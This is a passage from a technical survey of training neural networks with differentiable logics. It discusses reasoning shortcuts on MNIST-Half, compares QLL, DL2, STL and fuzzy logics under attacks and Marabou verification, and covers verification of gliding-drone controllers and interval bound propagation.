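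The 2025 paper also measures logical consistency by averaging the truth degree of a classical tautology over all possible degrees of its parts. For "P or not P", the Gödel average is the integral of max(p, 1 − p) from 0 to 1, which is 0.75. The product average is 0.83 and the Łukasiewicz average is 1. Over a list of such tautologies, the averages are 0.60 for Gödel, 0.78 for product with its "not a, or c" implication and 0.93 for Łukasiewicz. This measure is a poor guide to training. On Fashion-MNIST in 2023, the Łukasiewicz implication lowered prediction accuracy by 13 points, while the less consistent product implication lowered it by less than one point.

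The 2026 experiments on quantitative linear logic set λ with a gradient-based formula instead of searching for a value. The formula's factor of one half is still a choice, and a different factor might favour a different logic.

### Right sums, wrong digits

A network takes what researchers call a reasoning shortcut when it satisfies its rules but gives the concepts in them the wrong meaning. With the unlabelled sixes described earlier, for example, networks satisfied the rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. Networks can also learn a consistent but mistaken code for their concepts.

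Takemura and Inoue study this with a task called MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4. The network sees pairs of images and learns from their sums, and the training data contain only four combinations: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums fix the meaning of 0 and 1. The other two leave several possibilities:

| Image shows | Intended reading | Wrong reading A | Wrong reading B |
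|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Under reading A, the network computes 2 + 3 as 3 + 2 = 5 and 2 + 4 as 3 + 3 = 6. Both sums are right, so the loss is as low as it can be, and a test on the same four combinations would give a perfect score. But for a new combination, images of 3 and 4, reading A gives 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 7. If the classifier can also answer with digits above 4, there are six consistent readings instead of three.

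Ideally, the network would remain undecided in the face of this ambiguity, but the usual losses discourage that. Suppose it can't tell whether a pair with sum 5 is (2, 3) or (3, 2), and gives each image a probability of 0.5 of being a 2 and 0.5 of being a 3. If the system treats the two outputs as independent, it calculates the probability of the sum 5 as 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because the other half goes to 2 + 2 and 3 + 3. Committing to either order raises the probability to 1 and so lowers the loss, even though the network has no grounds for choosing that order. In his 2024 thesis, Van Krieken discusses how this independence assumption relates to reasoning shortcuts.

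Adding the combination 0 + 2 = 2 removes the ambiguity. Since 0 is already fixed, the image of a 2 must mean 2, and the other sums then fix 3 and 4.

### A matrix encoding as a remedy

In July 2026, Takemura and Inoue proposed a form of differentiable logic programming to reduce such shortcuts. They store the rules in a matrix of zeros and ones, with one row for each rule and one column for each basic statement or its negation. Each statement has its own network output. For a forbidden combination, they add an artificial statement z that must be false and use the cross-entropy between z's truth degree and 0 as the loss.

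For the unlabelled sixes, z means "the rotated image is a 9 and the original image is not a 6". The method evaluates this with the Łukasiewicz "and". If the network gives the rotated image a score of 0.9 for "9" and the original image a score of 0.2 for "6", z has degree 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and the loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. Raising the score for "6" to 0.9 brings the loss to 0.

Takemura and Inoue compared their method with other systems on both tasks, averaging over 10 runs. DeepProbLog calculates probabilities from logic programs, and DeepStochLog calculates them from probabilistic grammars. NeurASP gets its gradients from a solver that enumerates solutions to the rules. For MNIST-Half, the table gives the share of digits recognised with the original four sums, with 0 + 2 = 2 added, and with 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 added as well. All figures are percentages.

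| System | Unlabelled sixes: all digits | Unlabelled sixes: sixes only | Half: 4 sums | Half: 5 sums | Half: 7 sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without logic | 88.4 | 0 | 21.1 | 26.2 | 30.4 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5 | 7.8 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 76.1 | 0 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 97.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
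| NeurASP | 87.6 | 0 | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Matrix method | 96.7 | 92.3 | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |

The matrix method is the only one that did well on both tasks once the sums were unambiguous. Takemura and Inoue attribute this to the direct link between each statement and one network output. They argue that this link forces the network to predict a single digit, whereas other systems can satisfy a rule by spreading partial truth over many digits.

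The formula for z does not support this explanation very well. In the example above, lowering the "9" rating from 0.9 to 0.2 also brings the loss to 0, and the slopes for the two corrections are equal, so the loss itself does not favour learning what a 6 looks like. After training, the matrix method still classified 77.7% of the rotated sixes as something other than 9, although it had also learned to recognise sixes. Takemura and Inoue concede that the direct link is not enough, since NeurASP also has one and recognised no sixes.

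The remedy was also weaker on related tasks. With the labels of the nines hidden instead, the matrix method recognised 65.6% of the nines and DeepStochLog recognised 96.2%. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the matrix method recognised 42.4% of unlabelled sixes and 19.4% of unlabelled nines.

Some of the low MNIST-Half scores reflect shortcuts, and others reflect failures of training. NeurASP and the matrix method scored about 41% with four sums, which is what a network would score on the standard test images if it classified 0 and 1 correctly but mixed up 2, 3 and 4. They probably learned shortcuts. Logic Tensor Networks scored 19.1% in every column, exactly what a network would score by labelling every image 0. Such a network gets three of the four sums wrong, so it hasn't learned a shortcut. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is lower than any constant answer from 0 to 4 would give. With five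 or more sums, only the intended labelling satisfies the rules, so low scores there can't be due to ambiguity.

The way the rules are written also affects accuracy. Takemura and Inoue's printed encoding requires a pair with sum 5 to be a 2 and a 3, which gives the network more information than the sum does. They ran NeurASP both with rules that list the digit pairs and with a compact rule that only adds two digits. With five sums, NeurASP recognised 97.4% of the digits using the listed pairs and 41.1% using the compact rule.

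### Fuzzy and probabilistic losses

Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that probabilistic logics might suit classifiers better than fuzzy ones. If so, probabilistic systems should learn concepts more accurately from the same rules. On two-digit addition they did not have a consistent advantage. Badreddine and colleagues set logLTN's results beside those that the developers of three other systems had reported:

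| System | 1,500 examples (%) | 15,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| logLTN | 88.3 | 95.6 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 95.2 |
| NeuPSL | 87.1 | 93.9 |
| DeepStochLog | – | 96.4 |

The differences are small, and since the figures come from separate papers, they may partly reflect different training settings.

The 2026 results on shortcuts are more dramatic but don't favour either family. On the unlabelled sixes, DeepStochLog was the best system and DeepProbLog recognised none, though both are probabilistic. Logic Tensor Networks recognised few sixes and the matrix method recognised most of them, though both use fuzzy operators. Semantic Loss recognised none. Takemura and Inoue class it as fuzzy, while van Krieken and colleagues class it as probabilistic.

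DeepProbLog scored 95.2% on ordinary addition but 0.2% on MNIST-Half, so results can depend heavily on the task and the training set-up. Takemura and Inoue trained every system for five passes over 10,000 examples, and some of the systems that failed might have needed longer training or other settings. A fair test of fuzzy against probabilistic losses would use the same network, rules and optimiser for both and tune the weight of each loss separately.

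## Attacks and exhaustive verification of trained image classifiers

Accuracy on sampled inputs cannot rule out violations on other inputs, so researchers have also tested trained networks with attacks and verifiers. The most detailed results come from Flinkow and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which compared quantitative linear logic (QLL) with six other differentiable logics.

### Three measures of one property

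Flinkow and colleagues took their measures from Casadio and colleagues, who asked whether a property holds, how easily an attacker can find a violation, and how often an ordinary user would meet one. Suppose a property P should hold throughout the cube B_ε(x̂) around each test image x̂. Write [s] for 1 if the statement s is true and 0 if it is false. Each measure is then an average over the test images:

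- Constraint accuracy averages [P(x)] over random points x in each cube.
- Constraint security averages [P(A(x̂))], where A(x̂) is the input that an attack on x̂ returns.
- Verified satisfaction averages [P(x) for every x in B_ε(x̂)], as far as a verifier can prove it.

For example, suppose a network violates the property in 5% of the cube around every image. Its constraint accuracy is 95% and its verified satisfaction is 0%. Its constraint security can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how good the attack is.

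The names vary between papers. Fischer and colleagues used "constraint accuracy" for the result of an attack, but here it always means the result of random sampling, so the two can't be compared directly.

### An early check with a verifier

Casadio and colleagues used DL2's translation to train networks with one hidden layer of 30 units on Fashion-MNIST and on ten classes of German traffic signs. They ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. The table gives verified satisfaction as a percentage.

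| Property used in training | Clothing: classification robustness | Clothing: standard robustness | Signs: classification robustness | Signs: standard robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Standard robustness | 2.0 | 65.8 | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| Lipschitz condition | 34.0 | 100 | 4.5 | 97.0 |

On the clothing images, training for strong classification robustness raised the number of provably robust images from three to four out of 200. Training for the Lipschitz condition worked far better. This condition limited the change in the output to 10 times the change in the input, so the output could move by at most 1 within the cube, while standard robustness allowed it to move by 10. Training for the stricter limit therefore made standard robustness easy to verify.

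Marabou did not prove the Lipschitz condition for any image. Casadio and colleagues consider this condition not yet feasible for verifiers like Marabou, so the verifier's limitations may partly explain the result. They also note that theory does not predict the 34% for classification robustness. Still, all these networks used the same logic, and the difference between 2% and 34% came from the choice of property.

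Verification is slow, so Casadio and colleagues recommended using constraint security to tune the training and verified satisfaction to confirm the result. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, reported results only from random sampling and attacks. They trained MNIST networks so that changing each pixel by up to 0.3 would move no output by more than 0.05. Constraint security was 0.5% for the ordinary network, 92.4% for the one trained with DL2 and 92.2% for the one trained with a fuzzy logic. Prediction accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.0% with DL2 and to 86.3% with the fuzzy logic. They cautioned that training with a logical loss gives almost no formal guarantees. Without a verifier, it is unknown how much of the 92% reflects violations that the attack missed.

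### How the 2026 comparison worked

The 2026 experiments measured all three quantities on the same networks. They covered five properties:

| Property | Images | ε | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | The true class has the highest logit |
| Strong classification robustness | MNIST | 0.1 | The true class's logit is at least 0.7 |
| Strong classification robustness | Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | The true class's logit is at least 0.6 |
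| Clothing/footwear | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | A garment's true class outscores all footwear, and vice versa |
| Not-Both | Dice | 4/255 | The network never predicts two opposite faces |
| Exactly-One | Dice | 4/255 | The network predicts one face from each opposite pair |

The dice set contains 340 colour photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Flinkow and colleagues trained on 272 of them and tested on the other 68. All the networks were small, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by two fully connected layers.

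For each setting, they trained five networks from different random seeds. They set λ with their gradient-based formula and didn't tune the training settings separately for each logic. They tested DL2, QLL and the logic based on Signal Temporal Logic (STL) on every property. The four fuzzy logics appear only in the results for MNIST classification robustness and the dice. The baseline networks learned from labelled images alone.

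Two versions of the attack were used to measure constraint security. One used the loss from the logic each network was trained with, and the other used the QLL loss for every network. Verification used Daggitt and colleagues' Vehicle, which passed queries to Marabou with a limit of 30 seconds each. Training took nearly four days of computing time and verification nearly nine, although only a random subset of the test images was verified.

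### One network under four tests

Results for the networks trained with Gödel logic for classification robustness on MNIST depend heavily on the test used. The networks classified 97.5% of the unmodified test images correctly.

| Test | Share passing (%) |
|---|---|
| Random points in the cube | 95.3 |
| Attack using the Gödel loss | 94.7 |
| Attack using the QLL loss | 0.3 |
| Proof by Marabou | 0.0 |

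Marabou found a nearby input that violated the property for 99.6% of the images it checked, and left the other 0.4% undecided. An engineer who attacked these networks with only the Gödel loss would have concluded that they were robust around nearly every image.

The cause is that the loss becomes constant once the property holds. Flinkow and colleagues used the residual implications, so if the true class has degree 0.9 and a rival has 0.05, the comparison between them has degree 1. A small change to the pixels might shift the degrees to 0.89 and 0.06, but the comparison would still have degree 1. When the true class leads all its rivals, every comparison equals 1 and so does their conjunction, so the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel is zero.

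When the slopes are zero, projected gradient descent does not move the input, so the attack can find a violation only if one of its starting points already violates the property. This makes it little better than random sampling. Consistent with this, the attack with the network's own loss gives a result within 2.3 percentage points of random sampling for all four fuzzy logics.

The QLL loss still has a nonzero slope. If the true class has logit 8 and the closest rival has logit 5, the slope with respect to the rival's logit at hardness 5 is only about 3 × 10⁻⁷, because the formula also compares the true class with itself. But the attack uses only the sign of the slope, so it still moves the input in a direction that favors the rival.

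The flat loss also weakens training, which uses the same search to choose its inputs. If the search returns an input at which the property holds, the logical loss also has zero gradient with respect to the weights, so the network learns only from the ordinary prediction loss. Flinkow and colleagues' rule for λ can scale up a tiny logical gradient, as in the QLL example, but not one that is exactly zero.

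### Classification robustness

The table gives the full results for MNIST at ε = 0.2, in per cent. The figures after ± are standard deviations over the five runs, and "undecided" means that Marabou timed out.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Random points | Own attack | QLL attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.6 | 94.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
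| Łukasiewicz | 97.6 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Product | 97.6 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Yager | 97.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| STL | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| QLL | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |

QLL ranks last when each network is attacked using its own loss, but first under verification. Using such attacks to choose a logic would have ruled out the only one that reliably produced provable robustness here. The advice to tune with constraint security therefore works only if every candidate is tested with the same strong attack.

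The fuzzy networks performed almost the same as the baseline under the QLL attack and the verifier. Marabou proved none of them robust, even when Flinkow and colleagues halved ε to 0.1. At that ε, it verified 88.2% of cases for QLL. The comparison covered fuzzy logics with residual implications but not the "not a, or c" implications, which keep a slope in many satisfied cases and did best in van Krieken and colleagues' accuracy experiments.

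DL2's standard deviation is twice its mean. One run near 49% and four near 1% would give almost exactly these figures, so DL2 training may have worked well once and failed four times. DL2 was also at a disadvantage because the objective that Flinkow and colleagues print maximises DL2's loss directly, and that loss is flat wherever the property holds. The comparison therefore tests DL2's connectives without the search that Fischer and colleagues designed for them, which uses the negated property.

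To explain the weakness of STL, Flinkow and colleagues point to its gradients, which differ considerably from those of an ordinary maximum. A flat loss can't be the explanation, because STL uses the whole real line. The gradients could steer an attack in the wrong direction. For example, if the true class leads two rivals by 1 and 1.5, the STL conjunction with ν = 5 is 1.038. Widening the larger lead to 1.6 lowers it to 1.028. An attack that seeks low values would therefore push the weaker rival further behind, although a violation requires some rival to catch up.

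QLL's mean of 46.0% is also uncertain. It exceeds DL2's by about 2.5 standard errors of the difference, which is fairly strong but not overwhelming evidence with five runs each. The undecided cases could not reverse the order of the means, because even if every undecided DL2 case were robust, DL2 would reach only 36.8%, below the 46.0% that Marabou proved for QLL. On Fashion-MNIST, Marabou verified 23.2 ± 9.6% of cases for QLL and none for DL2, and left 12.0% of the DL2 cases undecided.

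The experiment by Flinkow and colleagues lacks an important control, since its baseline had no adversarial training of any kind. At the hardness they used, 5, the QLL loss for classification robustness is the cross-entropy computed on the logits multiplied by 5, with the result divided by 5. Training on this loss at the worst input found is thus very close to the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017, which uses no logic. The experiment therefore shows that QLL beats the other logics on this property, but not whether it beats standard adversarial training.

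### Strong classification robustness

This property involves only one comparison, between the true class's logit y and a threshold δ, so the connectives make no difference. STL and QLL both use the loss δ − y, and DL2 uses the same loss with negative values replaced by 0.

| Training | MNIST: own attack (%) | MNIST: verified (%) | Fashion-MNIST: own attack (%) | Fashion-MNIST: verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
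| Baseline | – | 2.0 | – | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 | 15.2 |
| STL | 100 | 93.4 | 100 | 99.0 |
| QLL | 100 | 93.4 | 100 | 99.0 |

As expected, STL and QLL have identical results. The gap between them and DL2 is the clearest evidence in the experiments about the range of the loss, because only the range differs. Flinkow and colleagues suggest the gap may arise because a loss on the whole real line combines better with cross-entropy, or because it keeps a slope after the logit reaches the threshold.

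If the benefit comes from the remaining slope, a DL2 user could get much of it by training for a higher threshold than the one to be verified. For example, training with a threshold of 2 would keep the DL2 loss positive until the logit reached 2, leaving a margin above 0.7. The reported experiments do not include this test.

A network can also score higher on this property without becoming any better at resisting a change of label. For example, adding 5 to all ten logits raises the true class's logit by 5 but leaves the probabilities and the prediction loss unchanged. DL2 stops rewarding such a shift once the logit reaches the threshold at every input the search returns, whereas STL and QLL keep rewarding it.

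### Clothing and footwear

The clothing/footwear property requires a network not to confuse garments with shoes under attack. The network may classify an attacked image of a shirt as a coat, but not as a sneaker. Flinkow and colleagues trained STL and QLL networks with the sharpness parameter (ν for STL, the hardness p for QLL) set to 1, 2, 5 and 10.

| Training | Prediction accuracy (%) | Own attack (%) | QLL attack (%) | Verified (%) | Undecided (%) |
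|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87.4 | – | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 61.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 87.0 | 99.8 | 58.3 | 28.4 ± 16.0 | 34.4 |
| STL, ν = 5 | 87.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 |
| QLL, p = 1 | 84.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 85.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 88.0 ± 11.4 | 10.4 |

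This is QLL's most convincing result. Its lowest verified score, 87.2%, is well above the 67.6% that DL2 would reach if all its undecided cases held. However, QLL lowers prediction accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. The loss also compares the true class only with the classes in the other group, unlike ordinary cross-entropy.

The results for different values of p do not support one of the reasons given for QLL's design. Flinkow and colleagues expected training to benefit because the soft connectives approach the minimum and maximum as p grows. The softest setting, p = 1, gave the highest verified satisfaction, although the spreads at the higher settings are too wide to show that softer connectives are better.

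Attacks that use a network's own training loss miss violations here as well. The DL2 and STL networks resisted these attacks in the regions around 99.8% of the images, a higher share than for the QLL networks, but the QLL attack broke the property in the regions around roughly four images in ten.

### Dice

QLL and STL performed about equally on the dice, and one of the two properties was too hard for every logic. The table uses a sharpness of 5 for both STL and QLL.

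| Training | Not-Both: QLL attack (%) | Not-Both: verified (%) | Exactly-One: QLL attack (%) | Exactly-One: verified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.5 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 25.6 | 6.2 ± 6.2 |
| Gödel | 55.3 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 24.5 | 2.9 ± 4.2 |
| Łukasiewicz | 55.3 | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 27.0 | 5.9 ± 6.2 |
| Product | 57.6 | 12.9 ± 13.2 | 30.9 | 3.4 ± 3.4 |
| Yager | 65.6 | 11.8 ± 11.3 | 34.3 | 3.4 ± 3.1 |
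| DL2 | 65.0 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 34.1 | 3.2 ± 3.0 |
| STL | 97.4 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 44.7 | 10.6 ± 9.1 |
| QLL | 95.3 | 69.7 ± 17.4 | 49.7 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

For Not-Both, STL is slightly ahead at this setting, but with the best setting for each, QLL reaches 82.9% and STL 82.4%, which is no real difference. For Not-Both and strong classification robustness, the tables published by Flinkow and colleagues do not support their statement that QLL achieved substantially higher verified rates than every competitor on every constraint. Capucci and colleagues, two of whom also worked on these experiments, cite them as evidence that none of the most popular differentiable logics turns a low logical loss into good verification results. If STL counts as popular, it is an exception on these two properties.

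For Not-Both, the Gödel and Łukasiewicz networks match the baseline in prediction accuracy, verified satisfaction and undecided cases, including the standard deviations. Most likely, the logical loss had zero gradient throughout training, so adding it did not change the trained networks.

Exactly-One is much harder to satisfy because logits change continuously as the input moves through the cube. Suppose the network predicts a face whenever that face's logit is above 0. To switch from predicting a 1 to predicting the opposite face, a 6, it has to pass through a point where it predicts both or neither, unless both logits cross 0 at the same point. Exactly-One therefore requires, in effect, that the set of predicted faces stay the same throughout the cube. Not-Both is more lenient, since the network can satisfy it by predicting neither face on ambiguous inputs.

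QLL's 14.7% is 10 of the 68 test images, compared with about 7 for STL and 4 for the baseline. Given the spreads, the difference between QLL and STL could easily be due to chance.

For 49.7% of the dice images, the QLL attack found no nearby violation of Exactly-One in the QLL networks. Marabou proved the property for only 14.7% and left 5.9% undecided, so the attack missed a violation for at least 29% of the images. The gap is even larger for the baseline on Not-Both. An attack with the QLL loss is much more informative than one with a flat loss, but it can still greatly overstate how often a property holds.

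### Range or operators?

Two of the results help separate the effect of the loss's range from that of its operators, although Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not do so fully. Strong classification robustness isolates the effect of the range, because all three logics use the same comparison. For classification robustness, QLL and STL have the same range, but QLL reached 46.0% and STL 0%, so the choice of conjunction must matter too.

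The choice of conjunction made no visible difference among the fuzzy logics, whether it was the exact minimum (Gödel), an approximation to it (Yager) or neither (product). If the implications already give a flat loss, no conjunction can give it a nonzero gradient.

### Who ran the tests, and on what

QLL's designers ran the comparison and used the QLL loss to attack every network. The attack can't have made the other logics look worse than they are, since every violation it finds is a real input on which the network breaks the property. It could have made QLL look better than it is, because networks trained against one attack may resist that attack better than other attacks. The verifier guards against this bias, since its proofs and counterexamples do not depend on any training loss.

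The designers picked the properties, the residual implications for the fuzzy logics and the factor of one half in λ, and these choices could still have favoured QLL in other ways.

The small scale of the experiments is a more serious limitation. Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments purely demonstrative because the models, datasets and constraints are all far simpler than those in real applications. Larger networks might be easier to train to satisfy a property because they have more capacity, but they would also be harder to verify.

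Another verifier might settle some of the undecided cases. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a network that was also trained with a differentiable logic but predicts a number, rather than a class, from an image. The verifier α,β-CROWN established the network's robustness. On the same property, ERAN gave an inconclusive answer, two other verifiers could not handle the network's operations, and a fourth stopped with an error. An undecided result can therefore be due to the verifier as much as the network. Flinkow and colleagues chose Marabou because it accepts a wider class of properties than some other verifiers.

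No independent group appears to have repeated the 2026 comparison. Flinkow and colleagues have published their code and data, so others could add the missing adversarial-training baseline, train DL2 with a margin or run a different verifier on the same networks.

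## Drone controllers, and training methods that carry a guarantee

The inputs of a neural controller are physical quantities such as speeds, angles and positions, so an engineer can state a property for a whole range of flying conditions instead of a small cube around one image. Two papers from 2025 used such properties for the same small gliding drone. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues modelled the drone and tried to verify its controllers. Flinkow and colleagues trained controllers for it with differentiable logics, in the study that also covered standard robustness on MNIST.

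### The glider and its properties

The drone imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. In the simulation it is 7 centimetres long, weighs about a third of a gram and has no engine. It steers by shifting its centre of mass between 0.181 and 0.193 of its length from the middle, a range of less than a millimetre. The aim is to glide down the line y = −x, where x is the horizontal position and y the height, both in metres.

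The controller receives six numbers: two components of velocity, the pitch angle θ, its rate of change, and x and y. It returns one number, the position of the centre of mass. Kessler and colleagues trained it to imitate a conventional controller, using 24 recorded commands from each of nine simulated flights. Their networks had hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 units, while Flinkow and colleagues used layers of 64 and 32.

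Write z for the six inputs together. Flinkow and colleagues trained for four properties:

- Pitch down: if the drone is at least 2 metres above the line, f(z) ≥ 0.187.
- Neutral: if it is within 2 metres of the line and −0.786 ≤ θ ≤ −0.747, then 0.184 ≤ f(z) ≤ 0.19.
- Pitch up: if it is less than 2 metres above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, f(z) ≤ 0.187.
- Lipschitz: near a data point z₀ close to the line, |f(z) − f(z₀)| ≤ 0.3 ‖z − z₀‖.

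A controller that ignores its inputs and always returns 0.187 satisfies all four properties. As with the detector that never reports a pedestrian, these properties are useful only alongside a measure of how well the network performs its task.

### Preconditions as boxes

Each property has the form "for all z, P(z) implies Q(f(z))". Flinkow and colleagues turn P into a box (a hyper-rectangle), with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A condition such as −0.786 ≤ θ ≤ −0.747 sets the limits for θ, and any input that P does not mention keeps the range it has in the data. Joining two conditions with "and" intersects their boxes. The definition also covers "or" with unions and "not" with complements, but the results usually aren't boxes, and the software stores only one pair of limits per input.

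Projected gradient descent needs little change. After each step, it pulls each input back within its own limits. But the sides of a box can differ greatly in length. In the neutral property, the height can vary by 4 metres and the pitch angle by only 0.039 radians, so a step that suits one is far too large or too small for the other. Kessler and colleagues therefore rescaled all inputs to between 0 and 1. Flinkow and colleagues adapted AutoPGD to boxes and ran 50 steps from each of 80 starting points.

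Boxes can't express "2 metres above the line", because the condition x + y ≥ 2 relates two inputs. Flinkow and colleagues replaced x with its value at a data point, so when that value is 20, the condition becomes y ≥ −18. As printed, the new condition leaves the drone's own x free to take any value in the data. The box then includes x = 1, y = −10, which is 9 metres below the line, and the property requires the drone to pitch down there when it should pitch up.

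### What sampling and attacks found

The outputs span only 0.012, so the table gives the root-mean-square error as a percentage of that range. The other columns are constraint accuracy and constraint security.

| Property | Training | Error (%) | Random points (%) | Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down | Baseline | 3.0 | 96.9 | 34.4 |
| | DL2 | 5.5 | 100 | 98.4 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 5.7 | 100 | 98.4 |
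| Neutral | Baseline | 3.0 | 23.4 | 0 |
| | DL2 | 8.6 | 100 | 95.3 |
| | Gödel | 9.0 | 100 | 82.8 |
| | Yager | 9.4 | 100 | 85.9 |
| Pitch up | Baseline | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | DL2 | 10.2 | 100 | 95.3 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 9.7 | 100 | 92.2 |
| Lipschitz | Baseline | 3.0 | 57.8 | 0 |
| | DL2 | 15.4 | 100 | 71.9 |
| | Fuzzy logic | 18.0 | 100 | 93.8 |

Training with a logic raised constraint security by at least 64 percentage points for every property. It also raised the error, up to sixfold for the Lipschitz condition. For comparison, a controller that always returned the middle value of the output range would have an error of 29% if the correct outputs were spread evenly over that range.

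The differences between logics are weaker evidence. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so the test probably used 64 points. DL2 and Gödel logic would then differ by 8 test points on the neutral property, 61 against 53, and each result apparently comes from one network.

That gap also can't come from the connectives. The neutral property joins "f(z) is at least 0.184" and "f(z) is at most 0.19", which can't both fail. If the comparison that holds has degree 1, every t-norm by definition returns the other's degree. This explains why the Łukasiewicz and Reichenbach versions also scored 82.8%. DL2 differs from them on this property only in how it scores individual comparisons.

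### What Marabou could prove

Kessler and colleagues wrote similar properties in Vehicle, which passed them to Marabou. Marabou accepts linear relations between inputs, so they could state the distance from the line directly. They replaced the 2 metres with a threshold y* and looked for the value at which the proof succeeded. For the first two properties below, a smaller threshold is better. The "adversarial" network comes from their own training method, which uses no logic. This method searches around each training point for the steepest change in output and adds that slope to the loss.

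| Property | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down if y* above the line | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Pitch up if y* below the line | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Neutral near the line | failed | failed | – | – |
| Pitch up if just above the line and fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kessler and colleagues call the regions in the first two rows too wide to be useful in real applications. Some of the proofs may not cover any inputs at all. Flinkow and colleagues list data ranges of 0.48 to 41.71 for x and −41.68 to 4.20 for y, so the drone can be at most 45.91 metres above the line and 41.20 metres below it. If Marabou used the same ranges, no input meets the condition at a threshold of 46 in the first row or 42 in the second.

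Of the positions at least 2 metres above the line, about 13% meet the 30-metre threshold and about 19% meet the 27-metre threshold. Training with Gödel logic therefore gave the best result in the table, but the DL2 network did no better than the one trained without logic. The networks also differed in structure, and Kessler and colleagues say that this difference and unresolved problems with Marabou kept them from fully investigating the effect of the logics.

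The last row conflicts with the attack results. Kessler and colleagues report that this property was proved for every network at every threshold, yet the baseline network of Flinkow and colleagues violated the corresponding property at all the random points. A difference in network size is unlikely to explain such opposite results, so the two encodings probably differ. One visible difference is in the definition of "moving fast". Flinkow and colleagues print it as a condition on a velocity component that never takes the required values in their data, while Kessler and colleagues put the condition on the other component. Vehicle's single specification is meant to prevent such mismatches, but its compiler for losses was unfinished when Flinkow and colleagues wrote their paper, so they used a separate Python library.

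### Two inputs, and the whole flight

The Lipschitz condition compares the network's outputs at two inputs, but Marabou could not evaluate a network twice in one query. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the verifiers' standard query format can't express such properties without special tooling. Kessler and colleagues therefore stored two copies of the controller in one file, as a single network with twelve inputs. They also had to drop the distance between the inputs from the formula and instead limit the change in output to L*/ε, where ε is the size of the region and L* is a chosen constant. This limit tightens as the region grows, which is the reverse of a Lipschitz condition, so the results are hard to interpret. With ε = 0.001 and a limit of 0.01, Marabou verified 17.0% of the training points for the ordinary network and 23.9% for the adversarially trained one. With ε = 0.01, most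 queries for the ordinary network timed out.

None of these properties guarantees that the drone will follow the line. Kessler and colleagues started with the goal that the drone, from any starting state, comes within some distance of the line and stays there for as long as it flies. For the car in the crosswind, the network's property implied the safety of the whole system by a short induction, because the car's next position was a simple sum. The drone's motion obeys differential equations with many nonlinear terms for lift and drag, which Marabou can't handle.

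Kessler and colleagues therefore turned to CORA, a tool that computes a set containing every state the system could reach within a limited time. They let the drone's starting height range from 1.43 to 4.29 metres and fixed the other five quantities. After 20 seconds, every reachable position was within 2 metres of the line for the adversarially trained network, but not for the ordinary one. They did not report this test for the DL2 and Gödel networks. Even with this narrow starting range, they had to simplify the equations and divide the range into pieces to keep the computed sets from growing exponentially, and some runs took more than eight hours.

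### Bounding a network over a whole box

An attack searches a box for the worst input and may miss it. Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that may overestimate how bad the worst case is but never underestimates it. The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes the whole box through the network and computes a range that must contain each output.

Describe the box entering a layer by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the width of each side. A layer that computes Wz + b turns them into

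new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so its limits are simply the ReLU of the old limits. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations of the network, and one can differentiate it with respect to the weights.

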